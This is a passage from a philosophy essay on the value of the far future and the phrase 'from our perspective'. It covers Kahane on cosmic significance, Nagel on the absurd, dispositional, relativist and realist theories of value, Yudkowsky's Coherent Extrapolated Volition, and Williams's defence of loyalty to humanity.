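He gives two main reasons for thinking that our significance doesn't depend on Williams's metaethics. One is that the size of the universe doesn't affect whether value is objective. If science leaves no room for objective value, it would leave none even in a universe the size of a matchbox, and if there is objective value, it would exist in an infinite universe as well as in a small one. So people troubled by the size of the universe must be troubled by something other than a lack of objective value.

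The other reason is that value can come from us without applying only to things near us. Some philosophers think that mathematics depends on human minds, but they can still calculate the age of the universe. Similarly, someone who thinks pain is bad only because of our attitudes can still say it was bad that a mammal died in agony before humans existed. So even if Williams is right that our point of view is the source of all value, we can ask how much we matter when we take everything into account, and we may matter less than we would like.

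Kahane thinks that how much we matter from the cosmic standpoint depends on whether there is life elsewhere. He considers size irrelevant, since pain is as bad in a Lilliputian as in a giant, and a lone sufferer's pain is as bad in a vast empty hall as in a cramped closet. By the estimate he cites, the observable universe contains about 300 sextillion stars, but we have no evidence of life around any of them except our own. If life on Earth is all there is, it may be the only thing of value anywhere, and someone taking the cosmic standpoint would focus on one small planet. But we would be one civilisation among very many if the universe were full of them.

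The significance of human history can change while its value stays the same. Suppose that human history, past and future, is worth 100 in total. If nothing else has any value, it accounts for all the value in the universe. If there are 999 other civilisations, each also worth 100, our history is still worth 100 but accounts for only 0.1% of the total of 100,000.

This limits what we can learn from significance about whether a future is worthwhile. Kahane says that if others exist, our extinction would no longer matter as much. In the example, it would remove a smaller proportion of the total value, but exactly as much value as if we had been alone. Similarly, a patient's life is not worth less in a city of ten million than in a village of a hundred. But the doctor in the city may have other patients to see, and significance can help us decide how to divide limited attention.

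Kahane also suggests that being alone would make us more valuable, as an antique statue is worth more when no others like it survive. This seems less convincing for people than for statues. A child's happiness isn't worth less because other children are happy, and discovering music on another planet would give us no reason to think less of Bach.

Kahane's argument needs the premise that hardly anything else in the universe has value. But if the Grand Canyon has value even when nobody is looking at it, then so do the canyons on Mars, and probably on trillions of other planets, and together they might outweigh every living thing. Kahane finds this absurd. If God had to choose between a barren universe full of magnificent canyons and a dull-looking one with sentient life, God should clearly create the one with life. Even the early Moore called the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible".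 But a very small value multiplied by trillions could still be large, so Kahane concludes that unseen beauty either has no value of its own or has a lesser kind of value, no amount of which could outweigh the value of sentient beings. If he is right, beauty can't compensate for the lack of experience in the mindless future.

Kahane says that, from the cosmic standpoint, it is good that beings like us exist, but not especially important that they be human. If we died out and unrelated conscious beings appeared later, the universe would still contain something that mattered. But he reaches this conclusion by applying ordinary convictions about pain, thought and love to the whole universe, so the wider view gives him no new standard, let alone an incomprehensible one.

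### Nagel on stepping back

Thomas Nagel describes a different way of getting above human life, which is to stop taking it for granted. In his essay "The Absurd" (1971, included in *Mortal Questions*, 1979), he noted that our smallness and brevity seem closely connected with the feeling that life is meaningless, but that it isn't clear how.

Nagel's own explanation is that life is absurd because we take our lives seriously while always being able to see everything we are serious about as arbitrary or open to doubt. This explanation doesn't mention size. In a passage quoted in Modern Psychologist's *Nagel and Camus on the Absurd*, he compares stepping back from our lives to watching an ant struggle up a heap of sand. The essay *Life Absurd?* quotes another example, in which a mouse becomes self-aware. It would still be a mouse, so it would have to go back to its frantic little life, with doubts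 it couldn't answer and purposes it couldn't give up.

The self-aware mouse has begun to doubt its way of life without finding a better one, and we are in the same position when we step back from ours. Nagel therefore concludes, as quoted by Philosophy Break, that if nothing matters from this standpoint, then that doesn't matter either, and we can approach our lives with irony instead of heroism or despair.

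Any mind that can reflect on itself can doubt its own standards. A galaxy-being could look back at projects that had occupied it for ten thousand years and wonder what their point was. So our ability to doubt human standards doesn't show that they are worse than anyone else's.

Smyth offers, on Williams's behalf, a more modest account of stepping back. When we examine one of our attitudes from the outside, we try to justify it to an imagined person who lacks that attitude but shares some of our others. We never leave all our values behind, because we would then have nothing to examine the attitude with. To examine the first speaker's taste for novelty this way, we can imagine someone who loves people and hates suffering as much as we do but doesn't mind repetition. They would probably think the repetitive future was going very well, and the first speaker would need to tell them what they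 were missing.

### Landau on wide views and high standards

Other philosophers have thought that if we step back far enough, we see that human life has no meaning. Simon Blackburn, whom Kahane quotes, writes that to a witness who could see the whole of space and time, "nothing on the human scale will have meaning". Landau (2011) rejects this in *The meaning of life sub specie aeternitatis* (the Latin means "under the aspect of eternity"). He argues that whether we judge a life meaningful depends on the standard of meaningfulness we endorse, so a life can be meaningful even when we view it in the context of the whole cosmos.

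Landau is writing about the meaning of individual lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* notes that some philosophers distinguish this from importance relative to other beings in the universe. But his point applies to any judgment of worth. An astronomer who has surveyed thousands of planets has a very wide view, but her standard is modest, and she may be overjoyed to find a single bacterium on one of them. A father who thinks his daughter's life will be a waste unless she wins a Nobel Prize is applying a very demanding standard from a narrow view.

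The size of the universe does not by itself make the human future trivial. That conclusion also needs a standard, such as "nothing is worthwhile unless it affects a large part of the universe", which looks very hard to accept. By that standard, an exploding star is trivial too, since it affects only a tiny part of a universe at least 93 billion light years across. The same human lives would be worthwhile in a small enough universe and would gradually become worthless as it expanded, even if nothing in them changed. A cure for malaria would also be trivial, though few people who call the human future trivial would say so to a parent whose child has the disease.

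A different standard would count a future as worthwhile only if it contains something better than anything humans can achieve. This standard at least concerns what the future contains, but the size of the universe is irrelevant to it, and anyone who adopts it would have to defend it to people who think a good human life is already worth having.

Joshua Seachris argued in 2012 that Landau's distinction breaks down for the part of the cosmic perspective that he calls the ontological-normative component. Landau replied in *Standards, Perspectives, and the Meaning of Life* (2013) that Seachris's argument fails. If taking the cosmic perspective includes believing that God made the universe for a purpose, the perspective does seem to bring a standard with it, but the standard comes from the belief about God's purpose, which a person could hold without ever thinking about other galaxies.

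Another critic, the philosopher Hanson (not the economist), has disputed how Landau relates the cosmic perspective to judgments of meaning. *Can Lives Be Seen as Meaningful Within the Cosmic Context?* (2023) concludes that the two accounts are quite similar and that the disagreement is more about terminology than substance.

A bigger gap in Landau's position is that he doesn't say which standard to use. *Finding Meaning in an Imperfect World*, a review of his later book in The Philosophers' Magazine, criticizes him for giving no guidance on where to set the threshold for a meaningful life, and says he may have set it so low that nobody could fail to meet it. The distinction can show that the size of the universe doesn't force a demanding standard on us, but not that such a standard is wrong.

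### What incomprehensible standards require

A view from above would do very little to support the second speaker's appeal to incomprehensible standards, so pointing out that Williams has shown there is no such view doesn't answer the speaker. However much a cosmic viewer could see, it would still need a standard to judge by, like the cosmic observer looking at a world without art. We could question that standard just as we can question ours.

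The second speaker can instead rely on other possible valuers, who needn't see everything and could be as partial as we are, as long as they value things in a way we can't follow. This is Williams's third possibility, and he added that it was "quite vital" that we could respect their point of view. If we can't understand their standard, we would have to respect it on trust, as with the wiser beings whose word we might take. A relativist would still ask why their standard should trouble us.

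Alternatively, the second speaker can rely on mind-independent value. This version doesn't require other minds to judge anything, but it does require that value realism is true and that some goods are unendorsable. Realism alone doesn't guarantee the second condition.

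## Whose attitudes decide what is valuable

The second speaker's strongest appeal is to value that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Many philosophers doubt that such value exists. They think what is valuable depends on what someone values, or would value under good conditions. They then have to say whose attitudes count, and so who "we" are in "from our perspective".

An imaginary case shows how the main theories differ. Suppose a drug makes everyone who takes it endlessly fascinated by a four-minute recording of rain falling on a tin roof. Everybody chooses to take the drug, its effects are permanent, and children inherit them. Machines look after the crops and the hospitals. Three hundred years later, people still spend their days listening to the recording, and it delights them as much as it did the first time. They know how people used to live, and they pity us because they think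 we had novels and mountains but never noticed what was really worth our time.

Most of us would call this future a waste, or at least a great loss. The question is whether the listeners really disagree with us and, if so, whether they are wrong.

According to value realists, the listeners could be wrong, because the drug changed what people think of the recording but not what listening to it is worth. If we call the listeners' lives a waste and they call them splendid, we contradict each other, so at least one side is mistaken. We could be the ones who are mistaken, since the drug may work like a hearing aid and let people notice something that was there all along. A realist who thinks the listeners are mistaken instead needs an argument about the recording or the drug, because the number of people on each side doesn't show who is right.

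Simple subjectivists hold that to call something valuable is just to report that one values it. On this view, the listeners truthfully report that they value the recording, and we truthfully report that we don't. We disagree with them no more than a person who says "I don't live in Leeds" disagrees with another who says "I live in Leeds". This is hard to reconcile with the listeners' pity, since they clearly think we missed something. It also makes it almost impossible for people who know what they value to be mistaken about what is valuable.

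### Lewis's dispositional theory

On a dispositional theory, what is valuable is what we would value under suitable conditions. Bostrom relies on the philosopher David Lewis's version. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) asks what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

*What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) explains that, for Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes she didn't crave them desires cigarettes without valuing them. His ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance, in which we imagine the thing fully enough to know what it would be like. Who counts as "we" depends on how widely people share the relevant dispositions. At the extreme, someone who talks about what is valuable speaks only for himself.

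One attraction of the theory is that it connects value with motivation. Michael Smith explains why this connection is puzzling in the opening part of Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). When I judge that it is right to keep a promise, I seem to express a belief. The judgment also seems to guarantee that I have some motive to keep the promise. But motives consist partly of desires, and beliefs don't usually guarantee desires. Lewis's theory narrows this gap between belief and desire by treating a belief about what is valuable as a belief about our own desires. It doesn't close the gap completely, since someone can know what she would want to want and still not want it.

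The distinction between desiring and valuing matters for the listeners. Suppose the drug had made the recording fascinating and changed nothing else. Some listeners might then take off their headphones each night wishing they still cared about their gardens. They would desire listening without valuing it, as the smoker desires cigarettes. But the listeners in our case are glad to be as they are, so the drug must also have changed what they want to want.

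Requiring imaginative acquaintance doesn't disqualify them either. At twelve hours a day, a listener hears the recording a million times in about fifteen years, and nobody could be better acquainted with it. They may know less about the pleasures of novels, but we could let each of them read a few, and they would still return to the rain because of the drug. So the verdict on their lives depends on who "we" are.

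### Rigid and flexible readings

The "we" in "what we would value" can be read in two ways. On the *flexible* reading, it refers to people as they are at the time or in the case we are considering. On the *rigid* reading, it refers to people as they actually are now, whichever time or case we are considering.

Measuring height in feet shows the difference. If a foot is the length of the reigning king's foot, a new king with smaller feet increases everyone's height in feet. If it is the length of one particular king's foot, nobody's height changes when a new king takes the throne.

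On the flexible reading, the drug is like the small-footed king. People in the listeners' future would value the recording under ideal conditions, so listening is valuable there, and their future may well be worthwhile. The same would be true if the drug had made them love counting gravel. Anyone who feared that a future would be worthless could make it worthwhile by changing the people in it.

On the rigid reading, listening to the recording for three hundred years has little value, because we would not want to want it. It may have some value, since most of us value enjoyment and the listeners enjoy it greatly. But the drug doesn't add any value by altering what they want.

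The listeners can use the rigid reading too, and when they talk about people as they actually are now, they mean themselves. They can truly say that listening was always the best thing anyone could do, even in our century, when nobody did it. Both groups are right because they mean different things by "valuable". But the listeners might instead have inherited our word along with its reference to us, just as people might keep using a king's foot as their unit of length long after his death. In that case, their claim about listening contradicts ours and is false.

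| Reading | What we say | What the listeners say | Do we disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | "Listening is valuable in your time, though not in ours." | "Listening is valuable in our time, though not in yours." | No, both groups accept the same claims |
| Rigid, with each group referring to itself | "Listening is worth little, even in your time." | "Listening is the best thing there is, even in your time." | Only in appearance, because we talk past each other |
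| Rigid, with both groups referring to us | "Listening is worth little, even in your time." | "Listening is the best thing there is, even in your time." | Yes, and the listeners are wrong |

Many people will prefer a rigid reading, since on that reading a drug could not make just anything valuable. Lewis's theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but he says that "it comes too close for comfort".

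The rigid reading doesn't remove the discomfort. Suppose our ancestors had taken the drug. We would now be listeners, we would fix the meaning of "valuable" by our own dispositions, and we would be just as confident that novel readers waste their lives. On the rigid reading, we can't say that listening would then have been valuable. But we can still say that our standard depends on which drugs our ancestors happened to take, which was the original worry.

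### A fixed standard that humans happen to care about

In his essay "No License To Be Human", Yudkowsky argues that "right" names a fixed standard, defined without reference to humans, which humans happen to care about. On this view, kindness is good because it belongs to that standard, not because humans favour it.

In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky compares two kinds of calculator. One works out the answer to the sum you type in. The other works out what it will itself display when you type in that sum, so whatever it displays is correct. If people were like the second calculator, a drug that changed our answers about value would also change which answers were right. He thinks we are like the first, so the drug would not change which answers were right, just as two plus three would still be five if a drug made everyone answer "seven".

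Yudkowsky also thinks that when we judge the world, we compare it with a standard that is abstract in the way a number is. *By Which It May Be Judged* gives the example of a heap of two apples and a heap of three on a table. Multiplying the two numbers gives six, although you would not find a six if you ground up the table, or even the whole universe. He agrees that rightness isn't written on a stone tablet anywhere, but he doesn't think it needs to be.

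This is close to the rigid reading in which both groups refer to us, except that the rigid reading specifies the standard by describing it as ours, whereas Yudkowsky specifies it by its contents, whoever cares about them. (Similarly, "the number of planets" specifies a number by description, and "eight" names it directly.) If the listeners are still asking our question about what is worthwhile, they answer it wrongly. More likely, they now ask a different question and answer it correctly.

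The listeners could say the same about us, since their question is as fixed as ours. Yudkowsky can reply that judging which question is *better* again requires a standard, and that our question is better by our standard. But the listeners can make the same claim for their question, using their own standard. He avoids the conclusion he attacks in *The Meaning of Right*, that anything anyone wants is right, and he can explain why we needn't defer to the listeners, but he has no argument that would persuade a listener who doesn't already share our standard.

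### Disagreement without a mistake

Simple subjectivists say that both groups speak truly because they are talking about different things. Assessor relativists instead hold that "a life spent listening is worthless" is the same claim whoever says it, but that its truth depends on the standards of the person assessing it. On their view, we assess it as true, the listeners assess it as false, and no further fact makes either group the proper assessor.

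Part of the case for this kind of view comes from how people retract claims. Someone says her keys might be in the car, then finds them in her coat and says she was wrong. If she had meant only that this was possible given what she knew at the time, she would have nothing to take back. *Relativism and the Metaphysics of Value* (2021) identifies such retractions as the philosopher John MacFarlane's key evidence for relativism about claims of knowledge and possibility, though it calls the pattern "alleged".

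The listeners don't provide similar evidence about value, because both relativists and realists can explain why a listener would retract her earlier view. The day before she takes the drug, Ana says that a life spent listening would be worthless. The day after, she says, "I was wrong." A relativist can explain this by saying that Ana now assesses her old claim by new standards. A realist would also expect her to say it, whether the drug had improved her judgment or ruined it.

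Egan (2021), in *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?*, describes several views of this kind as motivated by the thought that the subject is not fully objective and that each of us is mostly right about it, although we think very different things. On these views, what it is correct to say can vary between people or over time. This suggests that Ana was right on both days. She might reasonably want more guidance before deciding whether to swallow the pill, but the relativist can offer her only the standards she has that day, and by those standards she should not swallow it.

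For a constructivist such as Sharon Street, what is valuable for an agent follows from the values the agent already holds, together with the facts. A listener can still be wrong about what is valuable for her. If she also cares about her father but forgets his birthday year after year because she is listening, she may be living badly by her own values. But if her values are consistent with one another and support listening, then listening is what is valuable for her. She can be right about what is valuable for her while we are right about what is valuable for us, and our values may still give us good reason to keep the drug away from our children.

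Simon Blackburn also begins with attitudes, but he thinks that when we call something valuable we express them rather than describe them, much as a crowd expresses support for a team by cheering. He calls his view quasi-realism because he thinks that people who start from attitudes can earn the right to talk as realists do. A realist might argue that value doesn't depend on attitudes because a life spent listening would be a waste even if everyone came to love it. Blackburn thinks this claim about waste expresses another attitude, which we have now towards futures in which everyone loves the recording, so anyone who opposes such futures can sincerely make it.

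So a quasi-realist can agree with most of us that the drug would not make listening worthwhile. The listeners express the opposite attitude. We disagree with them as two people planning a holiday disagree when one wants the sea and the other wants the mountains, and neither needs to be wrong about any fact. A critic may say that this gives us no grounds for calling the listeners *mistaken*. Blackburn can answer that we stand by our attitude and reject theirs when we call them mistaken. That answer will satisfy people who want to keep condemning the drug, but not those who hoped to prove to the listeners that they are wrong.

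### Street's evolutionary argument

Anyone who does hope for such a proof has a reason to be a realist. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value*, argues that realism, the view that there are truths about value that don't depend on our attitudes, cannot explain how we would know anything about value. She starts by claiming that evolution has had an enormous influence on what humans value. For example, parents who cared for their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, so it is not surprising that nearly everyone now thinks parents have reason to care for their children. Street then asks how this influence is related to the truths realists believe in.

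If evolution's influence on our value judgments is unrelated to the truth about what is valuable, it would be a remarkable coincidence for those judgments to have ended up anywhere near the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine your boat's course.

Suppose instead that evolution favoured ancestors who could grasp truths about value. This is a scientific claim, and there is a simpler explanation. Caring for children could have spread just because it kept children alive, whether or not parents had a reason to do it. Antirealists do not have to choose between these answers, because they think the truth about value depends on the attitudes that evolution helped to give us.

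Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept the first side of Street's dilemma if a particular claim about value is true, and the second side if it is false. Either way, the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about knowledge of value.

A realist could use the first half of this answer to defend our judgment that pain is bad. Evolution made us hate pain because it often accompanies injury, and as a result we came to believe that pain is bad. If pain really is bad, that belief is true, even though its truth played no part in its spread.

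Street can object that this assumes the claim in dispute, and that if we may assume pain is bad, we may also assume everything else that evolution has led us to believe about value. The realist can reply that we cannot check all our judgments at once without relying on some of them, just as an optician who tests your eyes has to rely on her own to read the results.

The handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) discusses another common response, the objection that if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for acting, it also refutes realism about reasons for believing. Few people want to say that what we have reason to believe about the age of the Earth depends on our attitudes. The parallel may not be complete, though. An ancestor who reasoned badly about where the lions were would probably have died young, but it is hard to see what she would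 have lost by being wrong about an attitude-independent truth about value.

If realism is true and these answers fail, we should trust human judgments about the far future very little. Our taste for novelty makes the repetitive future look empty, but on Yudkowsky's account, that taste evolved because exploring helped our ancestors, and it would have evolved whether or not novelty had any worth. This undermines the first speaker's verdict. It also undermines the second speaker's confidence that emotions and arts beyond our own would be wonderful, since evolution shaped our sense of what is wonderful too.

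If realism is true and Skarsaune's answer works, we can trust our judgments about the future roughly as much as the claims they start from, and some of those claims are more secure than others. Most people are much more certain that agony is bad than that another happy century adds nothing, so a realist could confidently condemn a future full of agony while remaining unsure about the listeners.

If realism is false, the origin of our taste for novelty does not show that the taste fails to match an independent truth about value, because there is no such truth. We might still reject the taste once we understood where it came from, as some people give up a wish for revenge, but we would be using our other values to correct it. This gives us some reason to trust a careful human judgment about the far future, as long as we know which humans' values it reflects.

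### Who "we" are

"We" could refer to the speaker alone, to living humans, to humans after ideal reflection, or to future people.

A speaker who calls things valuable based only on her own attitudes doesn't have to guess what others are like. If she would want to want new experiences, they are valuable in her sense, and she probably has some motive to seek them even if nobody agrees with her. But then the first speaker's claim that the future will stop being worthwhile is only about that speaker's own attitudes. Someone who loves repetition could say the opposite without the two of them disagreeing.

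Including more people creates a different problem. If something is valuable only when everyone in the group would value it, then music isn't valuable if even one ascetic wouldn't value it. In a group of billions, there might be nothing that passes this test. We could require only that most people would value it, but then we have to explain why the majority's dispositions determine what is valuable for everyone else.

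The case for using living humans' attitudes is that these people have to decide what to do, and we can ask them what they care about. However, this privileges whatever people think today. In some centuries, most living people would have approved of slavery. If the rigid reading had fixed the meaning of "valuable" by what those people valued, without allowing for better information, abolition might forever have counted as a loss.

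Future people's attitudes might seem to be the ones that should count, because the future will be theirs and there may be vastly more of them than of us. But what they value depends partly on what we do now. Suppose we can either put the drug on sale or destroy the formula. If we sell it, future people will be listeners and will be glad we sold it, whereas if we destroy it, they will love novelty and be glad we destroyed it. Each choice creates people who approve of it, so we cannot use their approval to decide. If we went by how *strongly* they would approve, we would have a reason to create people who are very easy to please.

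If I reach for a glass of poison because I think it is water, there is an obvious sense in which I don't want what I am reaching for. Perhaps what is valuable is what people would want after ideal reflection, once all such mistakes had been corrected. This would correct for our ignorance without giving up on our own values. But different people might reflect perfectly and still want different things, and it is not obvious which changes to a person count as reflection.

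### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) tried to work out a proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He asked what goal a superintelligent AI should start with, and he expected to revise his answer. But the proposal also describes in detail whose attitudes might count and what to do when they conflict.

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would be doing what he said, but he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose with that knowledge his volition.

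Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up farther together. It includes only wishes on which people's extrapolated volitions largely agree. Our wishes also help decide which of our desires it takes into account. Suppose Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but hopes one day to hate nobody. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it.

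Some volitions are harder to work out or to accept than others. A volition has *spread* if we can't predict it, perhaps because it depends on chance. It has *muddle* if it contradicts itself, as when you would want a banana only if you didn't get one. Its *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to you as you are now. You would readily agree with a short-distance volition. A medium-distance one would make sense to you only after a long education, and a long-distance one would seem "blankly incomprehensible".

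Long-distance volitions raise a version of the second speaker's worry, with our own grown-up selves as the strange judges. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot follow. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have. In general, he would give incomprehensible volitions much more power to forbid things than to demand them, though he later says this may not belong among the starting rules. He can imagine handing the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but adds that "I would want there to be a comprehensible reason."

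This seems a sensible way to treat what we earlier called ungraspable goods. We can keep open the possibility of reaching them, without giving up anything we already value. The rule doesn't help with unendorsable goods, because by definition no extrapolated version of us would endorse them.

The proposal's implications for the drug depend on when the extrapolation starts. Suppose it starts before anyone has taken the drug. Taking it is not a way of knowing more or thinking faster, so the listeners' opinions count only if people as they are now would, on reflection, want to become listeners or want their drugged selves to have a say. If the extrapolation starts a year after everyone has taken the drug, it starts from listeners, and learning more facts might not change them at all.

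Yudkowsky accepts that the direction of improvement has to come from the people we start with. He says you cannot ask which definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier, because you would already need to know what "flongy" means. The same goes for "wiser". So even if we idealise people, we still have to choose between rigid and flexible readings, because we have to say which people we are idealising.

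His own starting point is everyone alive, about six billion people at the time, partly because he doesn't want the programmers to impose their values on everyone else. He imagines al-Qaeda members writing the AI who are cautious enough to fear that they may be mistaken. They wonder what they would want an atheistic American Jew to do in their place. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless, since he would never do it. They might do better to tell him to include the whole world in the extrapolation, and they should then follow the same advice themselves. The population could decide later whether to include chimpanzees.

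This argument is about how to share power fairly among people who disagree. It does not show that something is valuable because living humans would want it, just as a group's fair vote on where to eat doesn't make the chosen restaurant's food better.

The extrapolation starts from living humans, but they may not like where it ends. Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to America in 2000. Abolitionists might have been glad that slavery was over, yet most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He thinks something about our future is guaranteed to horrify us, however good things get. He is therefore wary of giving the past a veto, though he considers appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

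He is hopeful that reflection would bring people closer together, because some disagreements rest on factual errors and others on impulses that people would rather not have. People who hate each other want opposite things, so their wishes tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. Coherence also depends on how strong and clear a preference is, not just on how many people hold it. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. If the weak preference has a strength of 1 and the strong one a strength of 7, the totals are 60 and 70.

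None of this guarantees that people would agree, or that they would agree on something good. Yudkowsky worries that only 20% of people might care about fairness, even on reflection, and that the other 80% might vote to let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings. He calls this a real possibility. He also says that the result of the extrapolation would have no moral authority and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. A dispositional theorist who defined value as whatever the process produced could not say this, because on that definition anyone who disagreed with the result would be wrong about what is valuable.

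The wishes might also not cohere at all. Yudkowsky would let the process extrapolate further and try one other order of working things out. If it still found no agreement, it should stop, because humanity would not want anything in this sense. Lewis might not have been surprised, given his conviction, quoted by Nolan, that values conflict "in ways that even God could not pursue some without betraying others". On this view, even one person who reflects perfectly may end up torn.

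Reflection could easily divide people over the listeners. Some might conclude that wanting novelty is a burden, and others that people without that desire have lost something irreplaceable. Readers of *Complex Novelty* already disagree in much this way about Peer and his table legs. If people still disagreed after ideal reflection, a dispositional theorist could say that neither novelty nor its absence is valuable for us as a whole, or that each is valuable for a different group. The first speaker could not then speak for humanity by saying "from our perspective", because humanity would have no single perspective.

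### When the phrase limits the claim

The first speaker added "from our perspective" to claim less, and on some theories it does limit the claim. For subjectivists and constructivists, things are valuable relative to someone's attitudes, and the phrase specifies whose. The phrase also limits the claim on the flexible reading of Lewis. On that reading, if the people in a future would value it, it is valuable there, and saying that it lacks value from our perspective means only that we would not value it.

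For assessor relativists, adding "by our standards" has the more surprising effect of ending the disagreement, because it replaces the claim that caused it. The listeners reject the claim that their lives are worthless, but they can accept that their lives are worthless *by our standards*, and they may feel rather sorry for us.

On the other theories, adding "from our perspective" doesn't change the claim about value. A realist can read the phrase as "as far as we can tell", but this expresses doubt about whether the future is worthless without making its worth depend on us. On the rigid reading, "valuable" already refers to what people like us would value. Yudkowsky's standard is the same whether or not we mention who cares about it. For Blackburn, anyone who calls a future worthless is already expressing their own attitude.

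If the phrase is redundant, the first speaker still claims the future will be worthless and has to defend that against anyone who thinks the listeners, the octopuses or a galaxy-being has something worth having. If the phrase limits the claim, those beings may be right to call their own futures worthwhile, and the first speaker has given no reason to think otherwise.

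## Loyalty to humanity as a reason

A mother may admit that the girl next door is cleverer than her own daughter and would get more out of university, and still spend her savings on her own daughter's education. She isn't misjudging either girl, because her reason is that she is her daughter's mother. The neighbour's mother has the same kind of reason to favour her own daughter.

On the loyalty reading, "from our perspective" works like "as her mother": it refers to a relationship that gives us a reason to prefer something. We could accept that a galaxy of strangers would be better than any human future and still have a reason to prefer a human future because it is ours. Philosophers call this a reason of partiality. The strangers would have a similar reason to prefer their own future, and neither side would have to reject the other's beliefs about value.

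So loyalty gives the first speaker no grounds for calling any future worthless. At most, it might give us a reason to keep humanity going even when we could have something better.

### Williams's wiser aliens

In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams uses a thought experiment to defend the extra weight we give to human beings. Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) discusses it at length. In the thought experiment, aliens who are cleverer and morally better than us conclude that the universe would be better off without our prejudices, or without us altogether. In the harder version, they would painlessly remove our prejudices and as many of our cultural peculiarities as necessary.

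Williams suspects that people who think species doesn't matter might end up collaborating. If they felt like resisting, they would have to wonder whether the feeling was "just another self-serving prejudice". He compares humans who resist to an ethnic or cultural group that refuses to let another group dominate or absorb it. They would be acting out of loyalty to their species, an idea he thinks we already rely on whenever we give people special consideration because they are human. He knows that group loyalty often comes with lies and violence, but he doesn't think this is enough to discredit it.

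According to Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), Williams thought only one question would be left: "Which side are you on?" The post argues that a moral civilisation is unlikely ever to put us in this position, because it would adopt something like science fiction's "prime directive" against interfering with less developed cultures. But such a rule could have exceptions. If we discovered a society that tortured children for fun, some people would not feel bound to leave it alone.

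Peter Singer answered that the courageous thing is to reject our tribal instincts and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right". He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded and far-sighted judge would find no alternative to removing us. But if removing us were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he would side with the aliens.

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu suggests that we could resist out of self-interest, much as a soldier might have most reason to desert even when morality requires him to die for his country. Grau replies that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether a moral theory that treats all species alike can justify resistance. On that question, Savulescu allows that we might have reason to save or create "vastly superior lives, rather than continue the human line". Singer accepts collaboration as a result of his theory, an answer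 Grau finds refreshingly candid. But Williams considered that result absurd and offered it as an objection to theories like Singer's, so neither has given the other a reason to change his mind.

The case also involves force, which makes it hard to tell what loyalty contributes. Suppose the aliens came for a peaceful civilisation of octopuses instead. Many of us would object, though we have no special loyalty to octopuses, because we think it wrong to remake anyone's mind against their will. The same objection applies when the aliens come for us. Singer can't rely much on this objection, since he judges acts by their consequences for everyone affected. But another theory could treat all species alike and still give every thinking being a right to be left alone. Our urge to resist the aliens is therefore weak evidence that we are, or should be, loyal to our species.

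### The comparison with racism

Savulescu mainly objects that favouring humans because they are human is no better than favouring white people because they are white. Williams thought the two attitudes differ because racists either discriminate without saying why or offer bad justifications, such as supposed differences in intelligence, while people who favour humans do so openly and see "it's a human being" as reason enough. Savulescu replies that this difference is accidental, since a racist could also treat race as reason enough.

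Grau answers that Williams was describing how the attitudes work, and that an accidental fact about us can still be a deep one. But Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, give a simpler explanation of why we have never had to justify favouring humans. As far as we know, only humans can understand the claim that someone is human, so nobody outside the favoured group has been able to ask for a justification, whereas victims of racism and sexism can.

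This explanation seems right, and it means that Williams has described our attitude well but hasn't defended it. (He granted that the difference doesn't prove the attitude isn't a prejudice.) The explanation doesn't show that loyalty to humanity *is* like racism either, but a defender still has to say how the two differ.

Savulescu's other objection is that species membership is arbitrary. He argues that being human only means having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed with other humans, and that neither matters morally. He asks us to suppose that half the people alive turn out to be made of silicon instead of carbon. He expects we wouldn't much mind, and concludes that we don't really care about species.

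Grau thinks we wouldn't mind because we would still count the silicon people as human. Like the philosophers Cora Diamond and Raimond Gaita, he means the everyday idea of a human being, which people had long before anyone knew about genes. Diamond pointed out that we don't eat our dead. A corpse can't think or feel, so respect for its present abilities can't explain why we refuse. Grau treats this as one of many practices showing that valuing humanity is more than valuing consciousness or rationality.

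His answer to the silicon case is convincing, but it weakens the link between loyalty and our species. We would presumably count the silicon people as human because they have lived among us as neighbours and friends, and a future being without human biology could do the same. Diamond's example can be read the same way, since many people would refuse to eat a dog they had lived with.

Savulescu also objects to Williams's general view of reasons, which holds that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motives she already has. Savulescu says this view would allow anything, and that parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to. Grau replies that deliberation and imagination can bring people to care about things they are now indifferent to. He adds that if some reasons don't depend on our motives, a reason to care about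 humanity could be one of them. The objection is therefore no stronger against loyalty to humanity than against concern for anything else.

Grau doubts that the wider dispute will ever end, because he thinks it comes from a difference in sensibility between people who expect moral theory to correct our practices and people who don't. Jeff McMahan, who belongs to the first group, admits that the way we treat the dead is hard to justify on his theory. He asks whether this counts against the theory or against the practices.

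### Cohen on keeping what we have

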